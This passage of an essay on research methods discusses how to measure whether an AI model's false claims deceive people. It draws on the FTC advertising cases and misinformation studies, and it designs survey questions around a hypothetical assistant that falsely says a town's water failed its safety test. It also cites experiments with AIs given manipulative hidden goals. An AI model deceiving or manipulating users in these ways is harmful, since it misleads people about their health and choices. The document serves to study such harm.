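| Advil | 62.3% | 31.2% |
| Motrin | 61.4% | 35.0% |
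| Aleve | 51.4% | 19.9% |
| Tylenol | 43.8% | 22.4% |
| Bayer | 41.3% | 27.1% |

Each brand's users rated it more highly than non-users did. People choose a painkiller because they think it works, and they can't easily tell whether another would have worked better. The FTC therefore compared how Doan's users rated Doan's with how users of other brands rated theirs, and compared non-users' ratings of each brand separately. Comparing Doan's users with the general public would have exaggerated the effect of the advertising.

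For the other brands, an average of 52% of users and 27% of non-users thought the brand was superior for back pain. Doan's exceeded these averages by about 27 and 17 percentage points. These gaps are much better evidence of the campaign's effect than the Doan's figures of 79% and 45% alone, although other differences between Doan's and those brands may explain part of the gaps.

A survey by Jacob Jacoby, one of Novartis's experts, suggests that the gap between brands may also depend less on the wording than the percentages themselves do. In that survey, 38% of Doan's users called it more effective, about half the NFO figure. But this was still 15 points more than the share of Advil users who said the same of Advil, close to the 17-point gap in the NFO survey. The gaps for Tylenol differed more between the two surveys, at 21 and 35 points.

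Novartis objected that the NFO survey left out people who had never heard of Doan's, who made up 31% of those with back pain. The FTC replied that only people who know a product can have a belief about it. That makes sense when looking for a false belief, but the percentages therefore describe only people who knew the brand, not everyone with back pain.

### Can people believe an advertisement they don't remember?

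Novartis also argued that an advertisement could not have left a lasting belief if hardly anyone could recall it after three days. In another survey, only 2% of people mentioned any Doan's advertising without prompting. Swindle found this persuasive and thought it far more plausible that the advertisements had made little impression.

The FTC answered that the telephone tests measured what people remembered the advertisements saying, not what they believed about the pill. Jacoby had conceded that people can form a belief from an advertisement and keep it without recalling the advertisement, which would put them in Ines's position.

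The FTC was probably right that low recall doesn't rule out belief. But an advertiser could fairly complain that high recall helped to show that belief in Listerine would last, while low recall did little to show that belief in Doan's would fade. If recall is a poor guide to belief, it should have carried less weight against Listerine too.

### Where else the belief could have come from

Swindle's strongest point was that nobody had asked the people in the NFO survey whether they had seen the advertisements. Michael Mazis, the marketing expert for the FTC's lawyers, had left the question out because people might not reliably remember advertisements that had stopped six months earlier. Asking might not have settled much anyway. If people who remembered the advertisements had thought more highly of Doan's, that could have been because satisfied users pay more attention to advertisements for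 their own brand.

Between 1987 and 1996, beliefs about Doan's improved relative to its rivals on the points the advertisements made. Mazis compared surveys from the two years and found that, relative to Advil, Bayer and Tylenol, belief in the superiority of Doan's had risen by 0.5 to 1.25 points on a seven-point scale, and belief that it had a special ingredient by 0.75 to 1.875 points. On safety, which the campaign never mentioned, ratings of Doan's fell roughly in line with the others. People might have thought Doan's superior because its makers had sold it specifically for backache for ninety years, but the FTC replied that the brand still had a weak image in 1987, after nearly all of that time.

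The comparison of the 1987 and 1996 surveys is the best evidence in the case that the advertising had an effect, but it has weaknesses. The administrative law judge rejected it because the 1987 survey was done by telephone and the 1996 one by mail, with different questions. According to the appeals court's opinion, published on FindLaw as *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission*, Mazis found only a slight rise in belief about Doan's. Belief in the other brands had fallen. The comparison therefore supports a sizeable effect only if belief in Doan's would also have fallen without the campaign.

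The company had also introduced Extra Strength Doan's in late 1987, just before the campaign began. A stronger pill could have led people to think that Doan's worked better, and a comparison of 1987 with 1996 can't separate the pill's effect from the effect of the advertisements. It is harder to see why a larger dose would make people believe that Doan's had a special ingredient.

Even if the advertisements caused the belief, a single survey six months later couldn't show how quickly it was fading. Mazis said the belief would last "for quite some time" but gave no figure. Swindle thought the FTC had to show that it would last at least until July 2000, when the correction could first end. The Listerine case, by contrast, had eight years of similar surveys and two numerical forecasts.

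The FTC ordered the correction in 1999, and the appeals court upheld the order in 2000. The judges called the evidence "thin and somewhat fragmentary" but found it sufficient. They had to decide only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's conclusion, so their ruling doesn't mean the surveys measured the effect well. Novartis had meanwhile stopped advertising Doan's. According to HBW Insight, the amended order required the correction on the packaging for five years if the company ran no advertisements.

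The FTC also had evidence on whether the correction would work. Mazis tested it in newspaper inserts, and 75% of people agreed that the insert implied Doan's was about as effective as other pain relievers, while 17% thought it implied Doan's was more effective. The test showed that most people understood the correction, but not whether they believed it. Mazis also cited studies of earlier corrective advertising in which false beliefs had declined.

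Rival brands and earlier surveys were imperfect substitutes for a control group. Warner-Lambert came closer to having one when it ran a separate Listerine campaign only on the West Coast for a year. Opinions of the mouthwash's taste changed markedly there and stayed the same elsewhere in the country. The colds claim and the Doan's claim had both run nationally, so the FTC had no unexposed region to use for comparison. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a chatbot that had given everyone the same false answer for years.

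## Questions that separate "the AI said it" from "it is true"

The table compares the questions that people answered in the cases so far.

| Case | What people had to answer | What the answer shows | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign and yield sign | Which of these two slides did you see? | A mixture of memory, belief and the wish to help | Why someone chose the wrong slide |
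| Suggested screwdriver | Did you see it or read about it? | Source memory | Whether the person believed the narrative |
| AI police interviewer | "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?" | A mixture of false memory, belief and recall | Where the person got the tattoo from |
| Chatbot discussing an article | Did this point appear in the article? | Source memory | Whether the person thinks the point is true |
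| Deceptive AI verdicts | "Do you think the statement in the grey box is true or false?" | Belief, or deference to the verdict on the screen | Whether the answer lasts once the AI is gone |
| Trivia from six websites | Is this statement new? If not, which site had it? | Recognition and source memory | Belief |
| Ideas from a chatbot | Did you have this idea alone or with AI? | Source memory | Whether the person agrees with the idea |
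| Repeated trivia | How true is this statement? | Belief, usually weak | In most experiments, where the person thinks it came from |
| Articles credited to *Pravda* and others | What did the article say, who was its source, and what is your own opinion? | Recall, source memory and belief, each separately | How opinions would have changed without the article |
| Human evolution, original wording | True or false? | Belief | Knowledge of the theory |
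| Human evolution, "According to the theory of evolution" | True or false? | Recall of what the theory says | Belief |
| Listerine surveys | What was a main idea of the advertising? Which mouthwashes are best against colds? | Recall and belief, in different groups | Whether people who recalled the claim also believed it |
| Doan's mall tests | What did the advertisement say or imply? | Recall | Belief |
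| Doan's mail survey | Is Doan's more effective for back pain than other pain relievers? | Belief | Whether the person had seen the advertisements |

In nearly all of these cases, people in quite different states of mind could give the same answer, and researchers could tell them apart only by asking something else. The 1951 Yale experiment with *Pravda* is the only one that measured recall, source memory and belief in the same people, and it had no control group. The cases also differ in what the researchers wanted to know. The science survey was meant to measure knowledge and partly measured belief, while a deception study has to measure belief and may partly measure recall. Another difference is the evidence people had. The robbery witnesses had watched a video, so it made sense to begin a question with "Did you see", whereas someone who asks an assistant about the tap water has usually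 seen nothing herself.

### Four questions about the tap water

Suppose some residents have read the assistant's false claim that the town's water failed its safety test. A control group has asked the same assistant about bus services. The next day, everyone answers four questions, each on its own page, and nobody can go back to change an answer.

| What it measures | Wording | Possible answers |
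|---|---|---|
| Action | "When you want a glass of water at home this week, where will you get it?" | Straight from the tap; from the tap, after boiling or filtering it; from a bottle; I don't know |
| Belief | "Do you think the town's tap water passed or failed its safety test last year?" | Definitely passed; probably passed; probably failed; definitely failed; I don't know |
| Attribution | "Did the assistant say that the town's tap water passed its safety test last year, that it failed, or neither?" | It said the water passed; it said the water failed; neither; I don't remember |
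| Source | "Before this questionnaire, where had you come across the idea that the town's tap water failed its safety test last year? Tick every answer that applies." | The assistant; a newspaper or news site; someone I know; the water company; I saw the test results; I worked it out myself; somewhere, but I don't remember where; nowhere |

The action question comes first because it doesn't mention the test or the assistant, so it can't remind anyone of either. If it followed the belief question, a resident who had just answered "probably failed" might choose bottled water just to be consistent.

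The belief question borrows "Do you think" from Danry and colleagues because the phrase shows that the question is about the reader's own opinion. "Really" or "actually" would do this more forcefully, but such words suggest that someone has said something untrue. The question also names both outcomes, because people tend to agree with statements whatever their content. "The water failed its test: true or false?" would therefore attract some "true" answers from people with no opinion. The belief question presupposes that a test took place, but the test was real, unlike the barn in Loftus's question about the sports car.

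The belief question doesn't mention the assistant, for two reasons. Mentioning it would remind readers like Owen of their grounds for doubt, and could also lead them to answer based on their general opinion of AI. Metzger and colleagues note that people often trust a text less when they think an AI wrote it, and that most of the experiments showing this drew attention to the author. If a resident answered "probably passed" to a question about the assistant's claim, her answer might reflect a low opinion of chatbots that she would never have thought about at the tap.

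The "I don't know" option lets people like Karl, who neither recall nor believe the claim, avoid guessing. But some people who lean slightly toward "failed" will also choose it, so the question will miss some weak beliefs.

The verb matters most in the attribution question. "Did the assistant point out that the water failed?" implies that the water failed, and "Did the assistant claim" suggests that it may not have. "Say" implies neither. Offering "passed" and "neither" as answers alongside "failed" makes it harder for someone who remembers nothing to guess the expected answer. The control group also answers this question, and its "failed" answers show how often people recall a claim the assistant never made to them. Such errors can be common. For example, a quarter of people credited Micrin mouthwash with Listerine's claim about colds.

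The source question uses "come across the idea" because "learn" and "find out" would imply that the idea is true. Readers can give several answers, since they may have met the claim in more than one place. "I worked it out myself" is an option because, as Zindulka and colleagues explain, people can mistake the ease of reading a text for a sign that they produced it, and chatbots write very readable text. The source question comes last because it is the only one that presents the false claim by itself.

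The list is probably a better choice here than a separate yes-or-no question about each source. Separate questions would catch people who tick the first plausible box and move on, but they encourage people to say "yes" to anything that feels familiar, as Dodson and Johnson's experiment with photographs suggests.

### How the four readers would answer

| Question | Marta (recalls and believes) | Owen (recalls only) | Ines (believes only) | Karl (neither) |
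|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | From the tap, after boiling | Straight from the tap | From a bottle | Straight from the tap |
| Belief | Definitely failed | Probably passed | Probably failed | I don't know |
| Attribution | It said the water failed | It said the water failed | I don't remember | I don't remember |
| Source | The assistant | The assistant | Somewhere, but I don't remember where | Nowhere |

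The belief and attribution questions are enough to tell all four apart. Marta and Owen give the same answers about the assistant but differ about the water. Ines agrees with Marta about the water but can't say what the assistant told her.

Her answers don't show that the assistant caused her belief, so researchers still need the control group to estimate how many people like her the assistant misled. She may also tick "a newspaper" on the source question because she confused the two sources or because a newspaper once printed something similar.

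The action question can check the belief question but can't replace it. Boiling water takes little effort and illness is unpleasant, so Owen might boil his for a few days even though he thinks the assistant was probably wrong. Karl might drink bottled water because he prefers the taste. The control group's answers account for Karl's habit, but not for Owen's caution, which the assistant caused without convincing him. People may also drink something other than what they say they will. In a laboratory, researchers could offer each participant a glass of the town's tap water or a sealed bottle and record which one they take.

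### Wording that mixes up the two

A researcher might replace the belief question with "What was the result of last year's safety test?" Readers like Owen will probably take this as a check on what they remember from the assistant's answer, even though it is worded as a question about the world. They would be less likely to do so if it appeared among other questions about the town, on topics the assistant never discussed, such as whether the library opens on Sundays. A vaguer introduction would also help. Danry and colleagues told participants at the start that they would ask about "attitudes towards information and AI systems", which may lead a reader to treat every later question as being about the AI.

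The opposite mistake is to ask what the assistant said without including the words "according to the assistant". A page headed "Questions about your conversation" might include the item "The town's water failed its safety test: true or false?" The researcher means the heading to apply to every item, but some readers will remember it while others will answer with what they believe about the water, and the results won't show who did which. The published report may also print the item without its heading, making it look like a measure of belief. Repeating "Did the assistant say" in each item is tedious but avoids both problems.

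Single-choice questions cause trouble when two answers can both be true, as "read" and "consistent" could be on the source test with the screwdriver. Metzger and colleagues also allowed only one answer per statement, which was reasonable because each statement had appeared on only one website. Outside the laboratory, someone might get a claim about the water from a chatbot on Monday and from a neighbor on Tuesday. If a researcher makes Marta choose between "I read it" and "I believe it", she has to leave one out even though both are true.

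Calling the source official changes what people believe as well as how they answer. The police chatbot's mention of records, for example, gave an unsure witness a reason to believe the tattoo existed and a hint about the expected answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that the perceived authority of AI systems may have contributed to their results. But everyone who used a chatbot in their experiment was told it belonged to the police, so the researchers couldn't compare it with the same chatbot under a neutral name.

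The questionnaire should therefore call the source "the assistant", even if the town council runs it. To study the effect of official branding, researchers can give half of the residents an assistant with the council's logo and the other half the same assistant without it, then ask both groups the same questions.

The AI's text also has to be hidden when people answer these questions. It was still visible when Danry and colleagues asked for second ratings. A resident who can see the assistant's answer may copy it into the belief question. The attribution question is affected even more, because it then tests reading instead of memory. Online studies can't fully prevent this, since most chatbots keep a history that people can reopen, but researchers can ask at the end whether anyone looked.

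### Telling people to keep the two apart

A short instruction might help readers tell the two kinds of question apart: "Some questions ask what you think is true, and others ask what the assistant said. The answers may be the same or different."

Some evidence suggests that drawing people's attention to sources changes their answers. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, cite an experiment by Lindsay and Johnson that found no misinformation effect when participants took a source test instead of choosing between two items. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* attributes the effect partly to memory and partly to the strategies people adopt for different kinds of test, and an instruction can change a strategy. But pointing people to the original event may not be enough. In the second session, Chan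 and colleagues asked participants to recall the video, and those who had talked to the generative chatbot still gave about as many false answers as before. Nobody took that test without being asked to recall the video, so the effect of the request is unknown.

None of this evidence comes from questions about belief in an AI's claim, and an instruction could distort the answers to those questions. Telling readers that the truth and the assistant's answer may differ mildly warns them about the assistant. Some readers who believed the claim when they opened the questionnaire may begin to doubt it, and others may mark "passed" to show they weren't fooled, so I would not show everyone the instruction.

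 It is safer to give it to a randomly chosen half of each group and compare the answers.

Some instructions from memory research would be worse. Lindsay told participants that the narrative contained no correct answers, which works well for finding people who have lost track of a source. In the tap-water study, telling readers to ignore whatever the assistant said would lead Marta to leave out her belief, because she knows it came from the assistant. The study would then miss the readers whom the assistant had most clearly deceived.

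### Warning people that the AI may have been wrong

The evidence on warnings is much stronger, though it comes from eyewitness studies without AI. Blank and Launay combined the results of 25 papers in which researchers warned participants just before the test. In the experiments that allowed a direct comparison, 42.3% of misled participants accepted the false detail without a warning and 28.5% with one. Among control participants, the figures were 17.7% and 19.5%. The gap between misled and control participants fell from about 25 percentage points to 9.

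The results varied a good deal between studies. Higham et al. (2017) also describe the evidence on late warnings as mixed, and find more consistent support for warnings that come before the misinformation. But a study of how an assistant's claim affects ordinary readers can't use an early warning, because it makes people read more critically and so changes how many of them initially believe the false claim.

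Warnings that mentioned possible errors were not significantly less effective than those that confirmed them. In three studies, researchers explained before the test why they had planted false details. No significant misinformation effect remained in those studies, although in a more cautious analysis their advantage over ordinary warnings was only marginal. Participants also learn from such an explanation which answers the researchers hope to see. Blank and Launay reply that knowing this can't produce correct answers unless people remember the original details.

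That reply doesn't apply to the tap water example. Warned witnesses could go back to their own memory of the event, and misled participants' accuracy on the original details rose from 51.5% to 63.3%. The residents have no memory of the safety test. A warned resident could rely on a general impression of the water company or answer "I don't know". She could also avoid the claim by choosing the opposite of whatever the assistant said, without having any view of her own.

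A drop in "failed" answers after a warning is also hard to interpret, because it includes both people like Owen and people who believed the claim until they heard the warning. Counting both groups as never deceived would understate the assistant's harm.

Researchers can still use a warning if they give it only to a separate group. Readers who say "failed" even after hearing that the assistant makes mistakes probably believe it, so the warned group gives a cautious, low estimate of how many readers believe the claim. The control group needs the same warning. Asking about something the assistant got right would also help, because a warning can make people reject true claims too. In Blank and Launay's analysis, the control groups' accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.4% after a warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

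### Paying for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to report what they think is true instead of what seems polite, loyal or expected. In American political surveys, small payments have often narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions, which suggests some people had been answering out of party loyalty. A payment might also discourage Owen from marking "failed" just to help the researcher.

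Paying people for correct answers doesn't stop them from giving wrong ones they believe. In the quiz experiment that compared AI persuaders with paid human ones, quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and they earned less when the AI argued for wrong ones. They had a financial reason to ignore the AI if they doubted it, so politeness is an unlikely explanation for their mistakes. Some may still have deferred to the AI because they had no better guess, and payment doesn't rule that out.

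A bonus also raises the question of who decides which answer is correct. If Owen thinks the researcher will mark his answer against the assistant's text, as a teacher would, the bonus gives him another reason to write "failed". The researcher could explain that the water company's published results will determine the correct answer. This would make the belief question clearer, but residents would also learn that the results exist and where to find them.

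If participants were paid for correct answers, many would look them up, especially in online studies. A resident who believed the assistant in the morning could search for the test results, find that the water had passed, and collect the bonus. The study would then record no deception. Short time limits reduce searching but also make people rely more on their first impression. Payment therefore suits supervised sessions better than online questionnaires.

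Bonuses also discourage people from admitting they don't know, because a guess might earn something and "I don't know" earns nothing. Paying a smaller, certain amount for "I don't know" would help. So would a paid version of the betting form from the eyewitness experiments, in which a resident divides 100 points between "passed" and "failed" and earns more the closer the division comes to the truth. The payment rule has to make honest bets the most profitable. If the bonus equals the points on the right answer, someone who is 60% sure of "failed" earns the most on average by putting all 100 points on it, which makes a weak belief look firm.

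## How mixing recall with belief distorts estimates of deception harm

No matter how carefully a researcher words the belief question, some readers will answer by reporting what the assistant said. The resulting error depends on how many readers recall the claim without believing it, and a small model shows how large the error can get.

### A model with 1,000 readers

Suppose 1,000 residents read the assistant's false claim about the tap water, and the researcher somehow knows what each of them remembers and believes.

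| Readers | Recall the claim | Believe it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Marta | Yes | Yes | 250 |
| Like Owen | Yes | No | 350 |
| Like Ines | No | Yes | 150 |
| Like Karl | No | No | 250 |

In a control group of 1,000 residents who never read the claim, 100 believe the water failed its test, so about 10% of readers would have believed it anyway. Since 40% of readers believe it, the deception-harm estimate should be 30 percentage points.

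Now suppose the researcher measures belief with a single true-or-false item. All 400 believers answer "true", and so do 140 (40%) of the 350 readers like Owen, who answer from recall. This brings measured belief to 54%. Nobody in the control group can answer from recall, so the control figure stays at 10% and the measured effect is 44 points. Nearly a third of that effect comes from people who don't believe the claim.

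The general formula uses five shares:

- a: readers who recall the claim and believe it
- b: readers who recall it and reject it
- c: readers who believe it without recalling it
- p: people in the control group who believe it
- q: the proportion of the readers in b who answer "true" from recall

The true effect is a + c − p. The measured effect is the true effect plus q × b.

The error, q × b, can be large even when the assistant deceives nobody. If 60% of readers recall a ridiculous claim but none believe it, the same 40% answering from recall would produce an apparent effect of 24 points.

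The error can also rank two assistants in the wrong order. Suppose one assistant has a true effect of 20 points, but words its claim so strikingly that 60% of its readers recall the claim and reject it. A second assistant's wording is duller but more convincing, so its true effect is 30 points and only 20% of its readers recall the claim and reject it. If q is 40%, the measured effect is 44 points for the first assistant and 38 for the second, which makes the less deceptive assistant look more deceptive.

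Guessing pushes the estimate the other way. A control group fully corrects for guesses only if the same number of people guess in both groups, but fewer people need to guess after reading the claim. Suppose that 20% of the people who neither recall nor believe the claim guess "true". That adds 50 of the 250 readers like Karl, for a total of 590 "true" answers among the readers, and 180 of the 900 people in the control group who don't believe the claim, for a total of 280. The measured effect is now 31 points, which is almost exactly right because two large errors happen to cancel. Adding an "I don't know" option could then make the estimate worse by removing the guesses but not the answers from recall.

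Researchers rarely know q, but they can put bounds on the true effect by also asking readers what the assistant said. In the model without guessing, 390 of the 540 "true" answers come from readers who recall the claim. Any number of these might only be reports of what the assistant said, but the other 150 can't be. The true effect is therefore between 5 points (15% minus 10%) and 44 points (54% minus 10%). That range is too wide to be of much use, so researchers still need a belief question that readers like Owen will understand.

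### Counting only believers who remember the source

To avoid inflated figures, a researcher might count only readers who both recall the claim and believe it. That gives 250 readers, or 25 points, since nobody in the control group recalls the claim.

This estimate is close to the true 30 points only because two errors partly cancel. Suppose the 100 readers who would have believed the claim anyway recall it as often as everyone else, at 60%. Then the count of 250 wrongly includes 60 of them, and the assistant deceived only the other 190. The count also leaves out 110 people the assistant deceived, who are among the 150 believers who forgot the source.

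Subtracting the control group's 10% from the 25% would give 15 points, but it would not fix this problem, because the 10% covers all believers in the control group while the 25% covers only readers who recall the claim.

The undercount also grows as people forget the source. If 100 of the readers like Marta forget it over the next month but still believe the claim, the count drops from 25 points to 15. The researcher might report that the deception was fading, even though just as many people still believed the false claim.

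### Dropping participants who fail a recall check

Many researchers ask participants what a text said and drop those who get it wrong, reasoning that a claim can't affect someone who never took it in. In the model, this would remove every reader like Ines. It can also undo the random assignment that makes the two groups comparable.

Suppose half of the residents distrust the water company. Of these, 20% already believe the water failed, while none of the other residents do. Suppose also that the assistant persuades nobody, so the true effect is zero. Distrustful residents find the claim more memorable, and 80% of them pass the recall check, compared with 20% of the rest. The control group's check is about bus services, and half of the distrustful residents and half of the rest pass it.

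| After dropping those who fail | Control group | Readers of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful residents left | 250 | 400 |
| Other residents left | 250 | 100 |
| Believe the water failed | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

The assistant now appears to have deceived 6% of the remaining readers. If residents who trusted the company had instead found the claim more surprising and remembered it better, so that the two pass rates were swapped, the estimated effect would have been minus 6 points.

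Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of bias can go in any direction and be of any size. They reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers had selected participants or adjusted results using something the treatment might have affected.

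Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,182 people said whether they would keep a Colorado judge in office. Learning that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who afterwards rated the judge's politics as close to their own, the same information seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The information had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were already more conservative than those who felt close to her without having read it.

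A recall check can also measure belief. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read a made-up news story about economic decline or prosperity and then said which one it described. Their answers reflected what they already thought about the economy. This is the reverse of Owen's misreading, because they answered an attribution question with their own beliefs. Dropping everyone who answered wrongly would tend to leave pessimists among the readers of bad news and optimists among the readers of good news, so the story would seem to have changed people's minds even if it hadn't.

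In the tap-water example, half of each group passed the check, and the result was still wrong. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, explain that equal failure rates don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may fail in each group. They repeated a survey experiment on whether Americans would support a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. The original researchers had dropped people who misreported how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones. Aronow and colleagues kept everyone and found that support was about as high when the advantage was moderate as when it was large. Some people had failed the check because they considered the moderate advantage they read about to be large, not because they had misread the text.

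The simplest remedy is to keep every participant in the analysis. The comparison then measures the effect of showing people the claim, even if they barely read it, as some do outside the laboratory. Researchers who want to exclude inattentive participants can test their attention before the assistant answers, since the answer can't affect an earlier test. But Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) warn in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that questions asked beforehand can change how people react to what they see next. An early question about trust in the water company might make residents suspicious of it, so the attention check should be about something unrelated.

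Researchers can still ask readers what they recall and report how many fall into each of the four positions, since this only describes the readers. The bias arises when researchers compare only some of those readers with the control group.

### Harm to people who don't believe the claim

A deception-harm estimate counts the people who hold a false belief, not the damage that follows. One objection is that this leaves out Owen, who may suffer or cause harm without believing the claim.

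He might tell a neighbor that the assistant said the water failed. If 70 of the 350 readers like Owen each tell one neighbor, and 30% of those neighbors believe it, another 21 people who weren't in the study have a false belief.

Owen might also take precautions. Boiling the water makes sense if the chance that it is unsafe, multiplied by the harm of falling ill, is greater than the bother of boiling. If falling ill would be 20 times as bad as boiling the water, he should boil it whenever he puts the risk above 5%. A false claim that raises his estimate from 1% to 10% would therefore be enough to justify boiling, even though he would still think the water was very probably safe. He may also come to believe the claim later if a sleeper effect occurs.

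Some evidence suggests that an AI can change what people say without changing what they think. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,272 Americans to write a social media post about a conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it, both before and after discussing the theory with an AI. When the AI argued against the theory, participants on average became less willing to spread it, even if their own belief had not fallen. The posts were hypothetical and this effect was beneficial, so the result only suggests that a misleading AI could make people more willing to spread a theory without increasing their belief in it.

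These harms are real, but counting Owen as deceived would be a poor way to measure them. Remembering the assistant's false claim can also help someone warn a neighbor not to rely on it, or recognize the claim when the water company corrects it. Researchers need to find out what people like Owen do with the claim, not just how many recall it.

### False beliefs that change nothing

The opposite objection is that many false beliefs do no harm. A resident who always drinks bottled water could wrongly believe for years that the tap water failed and do nothing differently.

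Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from trying to bypass someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behavior change in a way that is bad for them. Some laws focus on outcomes. The researchers note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

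In nine studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions separately. Participants either talked to an AI with a hidden goal or read one-sided information cards. In the health studies, an AI instructed to use manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences between two food supplements than the cards did. But there was no significant difference between the AI and the cards in whether people would give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement or ask to consult a health adviser. Since the cards were also one-sided, the AI may have affected behavior about as much as the cards did.

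Costello and colleagues found a similar gap when the AI argued for a conspiracy theory. Three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points on a 100-point scale. The share of participants who would publicly post in support of the theory rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points with those models, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe.

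An AI can also lead people to act on views they already hold. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not.

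In the tap-water model, the people most like those supporters are the 10% who would have believed the claim anyway. The deception-harm estimate rightly subtracts them, because the assistant didn't cause their belief. But the assistant may have led them to start buying bottled water.

The petition experiments also compared different AI models and persuasion strategies. Those that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, with correlations of 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight. Both comparisons had few conditions, and the eight strategies won similar numbers of signatures, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, researchers can't safely predict a change in behavior from a change in belief.

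A false belief can matter even if it changes nothing at first. The resident with the bottled water may one day vote on the water company's contract, and she presumably asked the assistant because she wanted to know the truth. She has been deceived either way, but a study that measures only belief can't show whether she has also lost money, time or health.

### Three figures instead of one

Researchers should therefore report recall, belief and action separately, each with a control group. The table shows this for the tap-water study. Its figures for readers' recall and belief are the model's, and the rest are invented.

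| | Readers of the claim | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say the assistant reported a failed test | 60% | 3% | 57 points |
| Believe the water failed | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Avoid drinking straight from the tap | 41% | 25% | 16 points |

Researchers could report that the claim gave about 30% of readers a false belief and raised the share avoiding the tap by 16 percentage points. They should not subtract 16 from 30 and conclude that 14% of readers have a harmless false belief, because some of the people who now avoid the tap may be like Owen.

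A well-known figure from before the current chatbots illustrates the problem. In December 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that fake news headlines fool American adults about 75% of the time. The polling company Ipsos had shown 3,015 people three headlines each from a list of five false ones about the US election, including one that said the Pope had endorsed Trump. People who said they had seen or heard about a story then rated the accuracy of its headline, and 75% of these ratings were "somewhat accurate" or "very accurate".

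Most people never rated the stories' accuracy because they didn't recall them, as Fortune (2016) pointed out. Calculations from the detailed results in Ipsos' *BuzzFeed Fake News* (2016) show that, on average, 17% of everyone asked recalled a given false headline. About 13% both recalled it and rated it at least somewhat accurate, and only about 6% recalled it and rated it very accurate.

But 13% isn't the share of people a headline fooled, either. Ipsos didn't ask people who failed to recall a story whether they thought it was true, so the figure leaves out anyone like Ines. It includes people who wrongly thought they had seen the story, a possibility BuzzFeed News acknowledged. Because the survey had no control group, the figure also includes people who would have found the claim plausible without seeing it.

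A more accurate headline would have been "Americans recall a typical fake election story 17% of the time, and most who do think it is accurate." The article could then have explained that the survey didn't show how many people believed a story because they had seen it, or what they did as a result. Similarly, instead of stating that a chatbot misled 36.4% of users, Chan and colleagues could have said that the share of "yes" answers about false details rose from 10.8% to 36.4%, and that they didn't measure belief or action separately.
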